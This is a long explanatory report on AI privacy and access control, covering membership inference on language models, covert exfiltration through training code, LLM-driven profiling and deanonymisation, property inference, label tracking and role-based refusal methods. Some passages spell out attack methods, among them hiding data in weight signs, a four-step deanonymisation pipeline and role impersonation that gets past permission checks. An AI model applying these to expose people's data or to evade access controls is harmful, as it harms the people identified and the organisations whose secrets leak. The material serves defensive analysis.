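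On a set of letters, half of them used in training, the first attack would be right 70% of the time and the second 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The second is still the greater threat, because the engineer can trust its results for those five colleagues. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the attack finds) at a low, fixed false-positive rate, often 1% or less.

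Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC is a convenient summary, but it can hide a small group of records that an attacker can identify with near certainty.

### Weak results on pretraining data

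Early studies reached different conclusions about whether membership inference works on large language models. Some reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of these compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, so an attack could do well by telling old text from new. In fairer comparisons, most attacks did hardly better than guessing. These attacks mostly used little compute and no shadow models, since few researchers can afford to train even one large model for the purpose.

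Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the full attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text, and used 128 of them for each likelihood-ratio test. For models trained in the normal way, with a single pass through a very large dataset, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

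Training on the same text more than once made the attack stronger. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another of the same design twice on half of it, which takes the same amount of computation. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used earlier, and longer texts were generally easier to detect than shorter ones.

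For many individual texts, just shuffling the training data differently could reverse the result. An attacker who is right on average may therefore have little idea whether the result for a particular document is correct.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the texts that their attack had found. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data. None was extractable in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore learn that a model was trained on a document without being able to extract it, and a company that tests only for extraction will miss this kind of leak.

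### Stronger results on fine-tuned models

The pump maker fine-tuned an existing model, which seems considerably riskier. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The attack found 66.3% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, while an earlier attack found 17.5% under the same conditions. The new attack needs no shadow models. The attacker compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's, concentrating on the words the fine-tuned model gets wrong, because both models usually predict the easy words well.

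At that success rate, the attack would correctly flag 66 of the 10,000 letters in the example and wrongly flag 99. A flagged letter would have a 40% chance of having been in the training data, compared with 1% for a letter picked at random. An engineer who already suspected something about a colleague might find that convincing, though it isn't proof.

Several differences between pretraining and fine-tuning probably explain the gap. Developers usually train on a large pretraining dataset once, but often repeat a small private dataset several times. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training overwrites its effects. Perhaps most important, the original model is often public. An attacker can use it to see how the model behaved before it was trained on the private data, and so has much less need for shadow models trained without the letter.

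No experiment has isolated these causes. Hayes and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results on repeated passes are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The two sets of results are also based on different measures, and both come from models far smaller than a current assistant. FlexOlmo's mathematics expert also trained three times on a fairly small dataset, and its extraction results provide some further support.

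### Data hidden by malicious training code

All these experiments concern memorisation that the developers did not intend. Song and colleagues studied a supplier of training software who wants the model to carry a customer's data out of the company. The customer runs the software on a secure computer that cannot send messages. The supplier sees neither the data nor the training, and waits until the customer publishes the model or lets outsiders query it.

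If the supplier can obtain the weights, the program can store the data directly in them. The final digits of a weight hardly affect a model's answers, so they can carry hidden text. The program can also store data in the sign of each weight, by adding a term to the loss function that looks like an ordinary technique for improving accuracy. With one such method, Song and colleagues built a text classifier that leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents and was as accurate as one trained normally.

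If the supplier can only query the trained model, the program adds artificial training examples whose "correct" answers encode the private data. The supplier later submits the same artificial inputs and recovers the data from the answers. The researchers reconstructed 17 complete photographs of faces from a classifier that could answer only "male" or "female", and so leaked one bit per query.

A modern model with 7 billion weights could hold more than 400,000 pages of plain text if each weight could carry one hidden bit. Rounding the weights would destroy any data hidden in their final digits, but would leave data hidden in their signs intact.

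An accuracy test would not reveal the hidden data. An extraction test would also miss it, because the model does not output the data as the continuation of a prefix. A clean test result therefore supports a lower label only if the company trusts the training code. Otherwise, the high-water mark is the sensible choice.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Legal authorities in Europe have given answers that appear to contradict one another, partly because they were answering different questions.

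Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that a stored language model does not contain personal data, because its weights record relations between fragments of words and not information about identifiable people. On this view, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the model itself, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but cannot demand access to the model or correction of its weights. The training still has to be lawful.

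In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Its Opinion 28/2024 says regulators must assess each model individually. They may treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is "insignificant". In judging that likelihood, they must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

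The board's position is more convincing than the Hamburg authority's. The authority is right that no single weight identifies anyone, but neither does any single bit in an encrypted file of names. If a prompt can reliably retrieve a letter with its recipient's name, then for the recipient's purposes the model contains that information. The experiments on whole books, published after both documents, make it harder to defend the claim that models never contain their training records.

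The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025, the court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a reproduction under copyright law, and that both the memorisation and the chatbot's output infringe copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. An account on Mondaq quotes token probabilities for the memorised text that were "often close to 100%", the same kind of evidence that Cooper and colleagues use.

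OpenAI had relied on an exception that permits copying for text and data mining. The court replied that memorisation does not serve any continuing analysis and leaves a reproduction in the finished model. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision concerns only the nine lyrics. It adds that the court referred to a Hungarian case, then pending before the EU's Court of Justice, which was expected to clarify the law. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

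A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had abandoned its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining issue was whether importing and distributing the model in the UK infringed copyright, which depended on whether the model was an "infringing copy" (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge found that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's pictures.

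Getty had not tried to prove that the model's weights contained copies of its works. It argued that it was enough if making the weights would have infringed copyright in the UK (quoted in Barry Sookman's 2025 commentary). The judge disagreed, holding that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports.

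The two judgments reached different results, but both findings are consistent with models that memorise some works and not others. The Munich court had evidence that particular lyrics were in particular models, whereas nobody in the London case had shown that any particular photograph was in the weights.

Neither court ruled on who inside an organisation should be allowed to use a model. Copyright protects an author's wording, while a sensitivity label protects the information, however it is worded. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a copy inside a model may matter under copyright law even if nobody has a practical way to extract it, whereas an owner choosing a label cares mainly about whether someone can. The board comes closest to the owner's question in its opinion, because it considers how likely extraction is and what means an attacker might use.

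### Setting a label from test results

Models retain only part of their training data, and they retain it unevenly. Always giving a model the same label as its training data would therefore restrict many models that hold almost nothing secret. But a rule against ever carrying the label over would have allowed the release of Llama 3.1, which contains most of the text of a bestseller. The pump maker can measure what its model retained better than any outside researcher can, because it knows exactly which letters it used.

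A sensible policy would start with the high-water mark and lower the label only on evidence. The company could run every personnel file through the finished model, calculate p for each passage unique to one file, count near matches, and look at the worst result for each employee instead of the average. It should run the same test on letters kept out of training, to see what the model can guess from the template alone. The basic test takes only one pass through the model for each passage, so testing even 10,000 letters would be practical.

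The company would then need to decide what probability is acceptable. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as the threshold for scientific evidence of memorisation, and do not suggest that lower probabilities are safe. If employees type the standard opening of a warning letter 5,000 times a year while drafting new ones, the model would produce a passage with a probability of 0.1% about five times a year without anyone attacking the system.

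The company should also run a membership inference test if the choice of training files is itself confidential. Testers should ask the model direct questions about named employees as well, because the other two tests would miss paraphrased information. If a letter can be extracted, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it.

Any such result is valid only for a limited time. The attack on fine-tuned models found nearly four times as many training records as its predecessor on the same test, so a model that passed an audit with the older attack could fail with the newer one. If the company keeps the assistant on its own computers, it can rerun the tests and raise the label if necessary. It cannot take back weights it has released, so it should require much stronger evidence before publishing a model than before giving its own engineers access to one.

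## Whether sensitive facts can be inferred from data with no sensitive label

If the pump maker trained its assistant only on public manuals, an extraction test would find nothing confidential in the weights, and the company could safely give the model its lowest label. An engineer could still paste forty project schedules into the assistant and ask it to infer which plant is likely to close.

This kind of inference has a different cause from a leak of training data, although people often describe it as one. A model can recite a warning letter only if it was trained on that letter, so the company can prevent the leak by checking the letter's label before training. But any capable model, from any supplier, can work out the closure from the schedules in its input and some general knowledge of how companies behave, so checking the labels on training data does not prevent it. Staab, Vero and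 colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, point out that memorisation threatens only data the model was trained on, whereas inference works on any text that someone supplies.

### Deducing personal facts from ordinary posts

In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a person complains online about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone mentions traffic near "the Industrial Area" and remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. The district suggests that the writer lives in Doha, and being at school in 2010 suggests an age of about 28 to 33. Neither writer stated an age or a home town.

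To test how often models can infer personal facts from text, Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income wherever they could work them out. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess agreed with the researchers 85.5% of the time. Agreement was higher for sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and lower for age (78.3%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that a model costs a hundredth as much as a human reader and takes 1/240 of the time.

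The human readers could see the names of the forums and use a search engine for hard cases, while the models got only the comments. But the readers' conclusions also served as the answer key, so the 85.5% figure measures how often the model agreed with careful readers, which may differ from how often it was right. The test also left out facts the readers could not work out. They were reasonably certain of only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight for each of 520 people). An attacker who picked a Reddit user at random would probably learn much less than the 85.5% figure suggests.

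Deleting the obvious details only partly prevents inference. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, people, organisations, dates and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the facts that human readers found easiest to infer, but by less than 8 for the hardest. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports the same weakness in browser extensions that warn people about personal details in their messages, which catch the name of a city but not a landmark that identifies it. The scanners that companies use to label old files probably have this weakness too.

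Later researchers have automated more of the work. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four cooperating AI agents that collect a user's posts and compile a profile. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares that system with a new one and with the simpler method of giving a model the person's whole history at once. On 269 invented users, all three scored between 86.7% and 88.7%. On 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments, the simple method scored 92.1% for age and sex, better than the other two. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the right age. All three methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results may understate what current models can do.

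Khan and colleagues' system also records which posts it bases each guess on. For the real users, it typically used about 3% of a person's posts. A model that saw only those posts inferred the fact 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it saw the same number of randomly chosen posts. Someone who has written 450 comments might protect a fact fairly well by deleting about 14 of them, but would have to run the attack to identify them.

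Inference also works on data that people did not write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini to guess facts about people from the advertisements they were shown. Gemini chose the right age bracket for 41% of them, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. It also did better than human annotators on employment and education, though both did poorly on income. This is much weaker than inference from text, but few organisations would consider a list of advertisements sensitive.

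### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

If an engineer at a pump maker complains about a failing valve on a public forum under a pseudonym, the post alone reveals little about the company. But a competitor that can connect the account to the engineer's LinkedIn page learns which company has the failing valve.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can make such connections. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and usernames from the profiles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

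The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and misidentified two, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. A company that circulates comments from an anonymous staff survey takes a similar and probably greater risk, because readers already know their colleagues.

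In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues used a four-step attack to look for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picks the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, checks the choice.
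4. GPT-5.2 also rates its confidence, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen level.

When that level was set so that 99% of the named matches were correct, the attack found 45.1% of the people. The search program alone found 4.4%. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in two places, the attack found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These rates are at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of the matches were correct.

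Lermen and colleagues accept that these success rates are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, since the Hacker News users had published the link themselves. A real attacker also has to deal with many accounts whose owners are not on the list at all. Let π be the share of accounts that do have a match on the list. Of those, the attack matches a share TPR correctly and a share FMR to the wrong person. Of the other accounts, it wrongly names somebody for a share FPIR. Then

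precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

Suppose a competitor checks 10,000 forum accounts against a list of the pump maker's staff, and 100 of the accounts belong to people on it. The attack correctly identifies 30 of the 100, confuses one with a colleague, and wrongly names an employee for 10 of the other 9,900 accounts. About 73% of the names it gives are correct. If only ten of the accounts belonged to staff, about 23% would be correct at the same rates.

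Lermen and colleagues report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This figure is much less reliable than the others because it requires the attack to wrongly match at most about one in a million unmatched accounts, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such accounts.

### Facts about a whole training set

In property inference, an attacker learns a general fact about a model's training data. This attack does depend on training, but labels on individual records can still fail to cover it. Suppose the pump maker fine-tunes a customer service chatbot on old customer emails, after removing the names and judging each email harmless. A competitor would want to know what share of those emails are complaints about cracked valves, but that figure doesn't appear in any of them.

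For n records, the attacker wants to know

r = (1/n) · Σ P(i)

where P(i) is 1 if record i has the property and 0 if it does not.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, using written conversations between patients and doctors. They took 29,791 conversations that made the patient's sex clear, fine-tuned models on 15,000 of them, and kept the rest for the attacker, who had to estimate the share of female patients in the training data. In a separate test on 50,000 conversations, the attacker had to estimate the shares concerning mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%).

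The simpler attack uses only ordinary questions. The attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", lets it write the rest many times, and counts how many of the invented patients are women. This was highly effective on models trained to continue whole conversations, since those models learn to write the patient's part as well as the doctor's. For models trained only to give the doctor's answers, an attack with shadow models often worked better. The attacker trains the shadow models on data with known shares of women, learns how that share affects how often certain words appear, and looks for the same pattern in the target model's answers.

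If the model's invented patients match the training data, the typical error after m answers is √(r(1 − r)/m), where r is the true share. With a true share of 30% and 1,000 answers, the error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the competitor could easily tell whether 30% or 40% of the pump maker's customers complained about valves. Asking more questions would not correct for a model that exaggerates or understates the share.

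Differential privacy gives limited protection, because the share hardly depends on any one record. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, propose adjusting the finished model instead. Further training rewards the model for answers that move the apparent share towards a figure the owner has chosen, such as a public average, so that the attacker gets the wrong estimate. They tested this on data in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, and report that it worked against existing attacks without making the models much less useful. They don't expect one adjustment to defeat every attack. The owner also has to know which share is secret, so the pump maker would need to identify its share of valve complaints as sensitive before a competitor thought to infer it.

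### Three documents and one secret

The pump maker and a partner in Bergen are secretly developing a pump for ships that run on liquid hydrogen. The project files are confidential, but three other documents carry no sensitive label.

| Document | Innocent explanation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A travel booking that sends three engineers to Bergen every other week | A customer there needs repairs | Long-term work in Bergen |
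| A supplier's invoice for seals that work at −253 °C | A laboratory needs spare parts | A pump for liquid hydrogen, which boils at about that temperature |
| A job advertisement for a service engineer in Bergen who knows ships' fuel systems | The company is expanding its service network | A product for ships |

Suppose an employee outside the project thinks there is a 1% chance that the company is working on such a pump, and that each document is ten times likelier to exist if it is. If the documents are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by ten:

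(1 / 99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10

The employee's estimate rises to about 9% after one document, 50% after two and 91% after all three. The true figure would be lower if the documents had a shared innocent explanation, such as a repair contract with a Norwegian shipyard.

None of the documents contains enough on its own to justify the label "confidential". The company could label them all confidential, but then it could not publish the job advertisement. Restricting every document that might contribute to some deduction would mean restricting nearly everything, which is Solove's objection to sensitive categories in privacy law.

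The high-water mark also gives the wrong result here. If the employee asks the assistant what the three documents have in common and it answers correctly, the answer is labeled "internal" at most, even though it contains the same secret as the confidential project files. The NSA and its partners advise classifying an output like its inputs, which would let the employee forward the answer to the whole company.

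Before companies had such assistants, this secret was fairly safe because the travel office, the purchasing department and the recruiters rarely read one another's documents. An assistant that can search everything an employee may read removes much of that protection without breaking any access rule. The experiments on Reddit users are only indirect evidence of how well an assistant would infer the secret, because none of them tested company secrets and a person's age or sex is much easier to guess than an unusual business plan.

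### The Pentagon's automated classification pilot

The same difficulty arises on a far larger scale in the Pentagon's pilot programme, which US Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo dated 5 October 2026. The Pentagon will run a small-scale test of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the first deployment must take place within 180 days, by early April 2027. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) indicates that the rollout was under way by late November.

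If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Specially designated officials have always made these decisions, which first make information secret. An Air Force notice in August said that hundreds of officials do this work with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much. The department also has about 140 million paper pages still to deal with.

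Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes, and that most information is not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that an AI system could make mistakes faster than people do, and that someone might share a wrongly classified file before anyone noticed. He also raised the problem of aggregation. As the department declassifies more material piece by piece, an adversary may be able to combine the pieces and infer something that is still secret.

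Checking each page correctly would not remove this danger, because every page might be harmless alone. Nor can anyone check every combination, since 140 million pages form nearly 10 quadrillion pairs. Before releasing a page, a system could instead search for related material, as an adversary would, and assess what the whole group reveals. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that the Air Force wants ACME to manage the whole process under Executive Order 13526. That order includes the rule on classification by compilation, so ACME could become the first practical means of applying the rule to a large archive. But if the Air Force measures ACME's success by the number of pages it clears, ACME could also release harmful combinations faster than officials ever did.

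### How far rules on collections can help

Defenders of classification can fairly reply that nobody promised a scheme would stop people from drawing conclusions. Intelligence analysts pieced together secrets from newspapers long before language models existed. The compilation rule and periodic reviews of what should be secret exist because officials knew this. Defenders can also point out that the Reddit users in these experiments had not classified anything, so the results do not show that a classification scheme failed.

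This reply is convincing when an organisation knows its secret and still controls most of the clues. The leader of the hydrogen project could list in an hour the details that would reveal it, such as the town and the temperature of the seals. The company could then restrict the bookings and the invoice to people on the project, and remove the reference to ships from the advertisement. In the example, withholding even one of the three documents reduces an outsider's certainty from 91% to 50%.

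It is much less convincing for secrets that nobody has recognised yet, such as the share of customers' emails that complain about valves. Periodic review also comes too late for anything already published. The company can raise the label on an old invoice, but it can't recall a job advertisement that competitors have saved. A future model may find a connection that today's models miss.

The falling cost of inference makes both weaknesses more serious. Lermen and colleagues think that models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator, and that the important change is the price. When an investigation took hours of expert work, an attacker needed a good reason to choose a target, and an official could reasonably ignore connections that only a very determined reader would find. At $4 each, a competitor could investigate a thousand of the pump maker's employees for $4,000 without suspecting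 that any of them knew anything. Officials deciding what to release can therefore rely much less on the assumption that nobody will read it all.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent such attacks by refusing suspicious requests, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that the models they tested refused few such requests, from none for Meta's to 10.7% for Google's. Limits on bulk downloads would slow an outsider but would do little against an employee who can already search the company's files.

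The pump maker can use cheap inference to protect itself. Before publishing a batch of documents, it could give them to a model with everything already public, ask what the company seems to be planning, and check which documents the correct guesses rely on. If the results of Khan and colleagues' experiments on personal facts also hold for company secrets, changing a few documents would remove much of the risk. Someone who knows the real plans has to judge the guesses, and the company should treat the correct ones as confidential, even though each document behind them is harmless on its own.

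## Whether one model can follow permissions that differ by user and change over time

An engineer and a personnel officer may ask the pump maker's assistant the same question about a colleague, and only the officer should get a full answer. The engineer may later join the personnel department, or a manager may restrict a project file that the model was already trained on. A file server handles both changes because it checks the current permissions whenever someone opens a file. To get the same result from a single model, the company could track labels through the model, train it to answer according to the user's role, or check permissions when it retrieves documents.

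### How labels accumulate

Under information flow control, if ℓ(d) is the set of people who may read document d, an answer based on n documents gets the label

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(d₁) ∩ ℓ(d₂) ∩ … ∩ ℓ(dₙ)

so only people who may read all n documents may read the answer.

An analyst can follow the code of ordinary software to show that a result used one input and ignored another, but no code describes what a language model does with its input. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each word draw on earlier ones, gives at least a little weight to everything. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that an input can decide the answer even if the model barely attends to it. Most systems therefore assume that every input influenced the output. For example, *SPA* (2026) describes an assistant whose output inherits the combined label of all its inputs, as does any action that depends on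 confidential data.

The cautious rule soon marks nearly everything as confidential. Suppose 5% of the documents that the assistant reads are confidential. An answer based on one randomly chosen document has a 5% chance of being marked confidential, and an answer based on 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The problem is worse if the assistant remembers earlier work. If a personnel officer asks about salaries in the morning and has the assistant draft a canteen notice in the afternoon, the notice will be marked confidential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and describes label tracking through language models as an open problem.

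Companies can slow the accumulation by dividing work among several AI agents, so that the agent that looks up salaries doesn't also write notices. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. The study simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 steps each, without running a language model, and counted the share of steps that ended up with a high-sensitivity label. In the simulation, any agent that handled or relayed labelled text permanently took on its label.

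The arrangement of the agents made a modest difference. With five working agents and four sensitive steps, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled steps to about 5 percentage points above the ideal, because the coordinator picked up labels from every agent. Letting all the agents message each other directly avoided this. Adding agents and giving the sensitive steps to only a few of them also helped, although more agents meant more connections to monitor. No arrangement prevented the problem entirely, as expected, since the simulation had no way to lower a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need declassification.

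*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a partial remedy in which the main agent hands the confidential file to a sub-agent, which returns its result in a sealed form. The main agent's own label rises only if it inspects the result. The pump maker's assistant could therefore have a sub-agent prepare a salary summary, then pass it unread to the personnel department, without making the rest of the day's work confidential. This doesn't work when the assistant needs the summary's contents to decide what to do next.

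### Tracking influence more finely

The cautious rule labels too much. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined whether text controlled by an attacker could pass through the model and reach a particular dangerous operation in the program. Reviewers found that it could in only 110 of 353 cases, so a rule that flagged every case would have been right 31% of the time.

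Generating an answer twice can make its label less restrictive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs influenced the first answer, then generates a second from those inputs alone. The second answer is about as useful as the first. The method probably falls short of strict non-interference, because it selects the inputs using an answer the model generated after reading all of them.

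Other researchers try to detect influence directly. *NeuroTaint*, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), missed 13 cases of real influence in 400 test scenarios and raised 16 false alarms. It missed some cases because the labelled text had changed what the agent did but left almost no trace in the wording of the action. If a warning letter leads the assistant to leave an engineer off a project list, the list reveals something about the letter without quoting it.

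Xu and colleagues measure the model's attention to each input while it produces its answer. A classifier trained on labeled examples then predicts whether the model used the input or only read it. This takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas asking another language model to judge takes about 13 seconds for each input.

The researchers choose in advance what share of real influences they are willing to miss, and set the classifier's threshold to match. In the simplest version of this method, they take n known cases of real influence, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and put the threshold at the k-th lowest. A new case drawn from the same population then has a chance of

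k / (n + 1)

of scoring below the threshold. With 999 known cases and the threshold at the tenth lowest score, the chance of a miss is 1%. Xu and colleagues use a version that allows for the similarity of cases from the same part of a program.

At a 1% limit, their tool removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of unnecessary labels, depending on the model, in tests on programs it had not trained on. In a test on an AI agent, it removed about half. This would make a labelled assistant much more usable, but the limit holds only on average and only for inputs that resemble those used to set it. If an assistant takes 20 steps, each with one confidential influence and a 1% chance of a miss, it has an 18% chance of dropping at least one label, assuming the misses are independent. An attacker can also look for unusual inputs on which the tool fails more often.

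Attention to the input also doesn't show how training data influenced an answer, so fine-grained tracking is useful only for documents the assistant reads while answering. For secrets in the weights, the company still needs the high-water mark or differential privacy.

### Teaching a model to answer by role

Another approach is to tell the model who is asking and train it to refuse what that person may not see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on databases, where a program can check every permission exactly. Each of the 233 databases had four roles; the broadest had full access, and the narrowest could see only a few harmless tables. The model received a question in English along with the user's permissions, and had to write a database query or refuse.

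They scored refusals with two measures. Recall (R) is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, and precision (P) is the share of its refusals that were correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On one collection of databases, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.797 and let through 29% of forbidden requests when it wrote the query and judged the permission in a single step. Adding a second model to check the query raised the score to 0.877 and cut the share of forbidden requests let through to 14%.

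A small model from Mistral, fine-tuned on permission decisions, scored even higher on the kind of database it was trained on, at 0.933. On the other collection, which had longer rules and more varied databases, it scored 0.663 and approved 19% of the forbidden requests. All three approaches got worse as the written policy grew longer. The two-model version fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

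An ordinary program would have done this job better. Klisura and colleagues used one to produce the answer key, by checking whether each query used only tables and columns the role could access. A company can run the same check on every query the model writes, or let the database enforce the permissions. The experiment is still informative for tasks such as summarising, where permitted and forbidden material isn't separated into tables and columns.

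Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models on data about invented companies with 20 roles each. The training data paired every question with some roles that were allowed an answer and others that were not. The most accurate models made the right decision about 90% of the time, but they approved 18.9% of unauthorised requests on one dataset and 25.2% on the other.

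Most of the difficulty came from real employees who, like the pump maker's engineer, asked for something reserved for another role. Even the best model refused these requests only 82% of the time on the first dataset and 75% on the second. By contrast, the models rejected nearly every request from a role that did not exist in the company.

### Steering the model and making it check first

Three methods from 2026 report much lower rates of leakage. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers. The developers record this activity, a long list of numbers h, for sample questions from each department, and average it to get an "anchor" c for that department. If a user with permission p asks a question that looks moderately risky, the system changes the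 activity to

h + α(c_p − h) − β · Σ(c_j − h)

where the sum covers the departments j that the user may not see. The second term pulls the model towards the permitted department and the third pushes it away from the others. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect. If the activity is very far from the permitted anchor, the system refuses instead.

On questions from five departments, the method reduced the violation score to between 0.005 and 0.009. The score counts words that belong to restricted departments, so it would miss a secret expressed in ordinary language. Models with no permission rules also scored only 0.025 to 0.047, which suggests that the test included few chances to leak. When users pretended to hold another role, 8–10% of their attempts still succeeded.

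*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares some authors with the anchor method and uses a harder test. The researchers placed medical and administrative records in the model's input and asked questions on behalf of users at four different access levels. Without rules, the models leaked restricted details in about 97% of cases. Writing the rules into the prompt reduced this to 9.0% for a model from Meta and 42.2% for one from Alibaba. *PERMIT* trains a very small set of extra weights for each access level to adjust the model's internal activity. This reduced leakage to 0.0% and 2.5%, respectively.

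*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out a permission check before it answers, stating what permission the question requires, what permission the user has, and whether they match. The company's system supplies the user's permissions in a part of the prompt that the user cannot edit. In tests, three models trained this way refused close to 100% of requests from users with no permission or the wrong one, and persuasive rewording rarely got around the check.

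The smallest of the three models was less reliable. On questions about dangerous science, it answered about 6.5% of requests from members of the public, and up to 9% when they disguised them. The method also made some permitted answers worse. On a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, each treated as a separate permission, the Mistral model answered 57.0% of the permitted questions correctly, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers were no worse on a test of phone commands, which had only a few permission labels.

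### A refusal rate is not a guarantee

All these experiments measure how often a model refused a particular set of questions, and even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a model leaks nothing in 1,000 independent tests, the usual statistical limit at 95% confidence still allows a true leakage rate of about 0.3%. A low rate also becomes less reassuring as people keep asking. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

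1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The better results in *Chain-of-Authorization* have a failure rate of 0.14%. At that rate, somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 75% chance of getting through at least once, if failures are independent. Real failures rarely are, and an attacker who finds one wording that works can keep using it.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make the same objection to any security check that relies on a model's judgement. A check that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy. They think a provable defence built on such a component may be impossible. In a non-interfering system, by contrast, restricted data has no path to the answer, whatever the user types.

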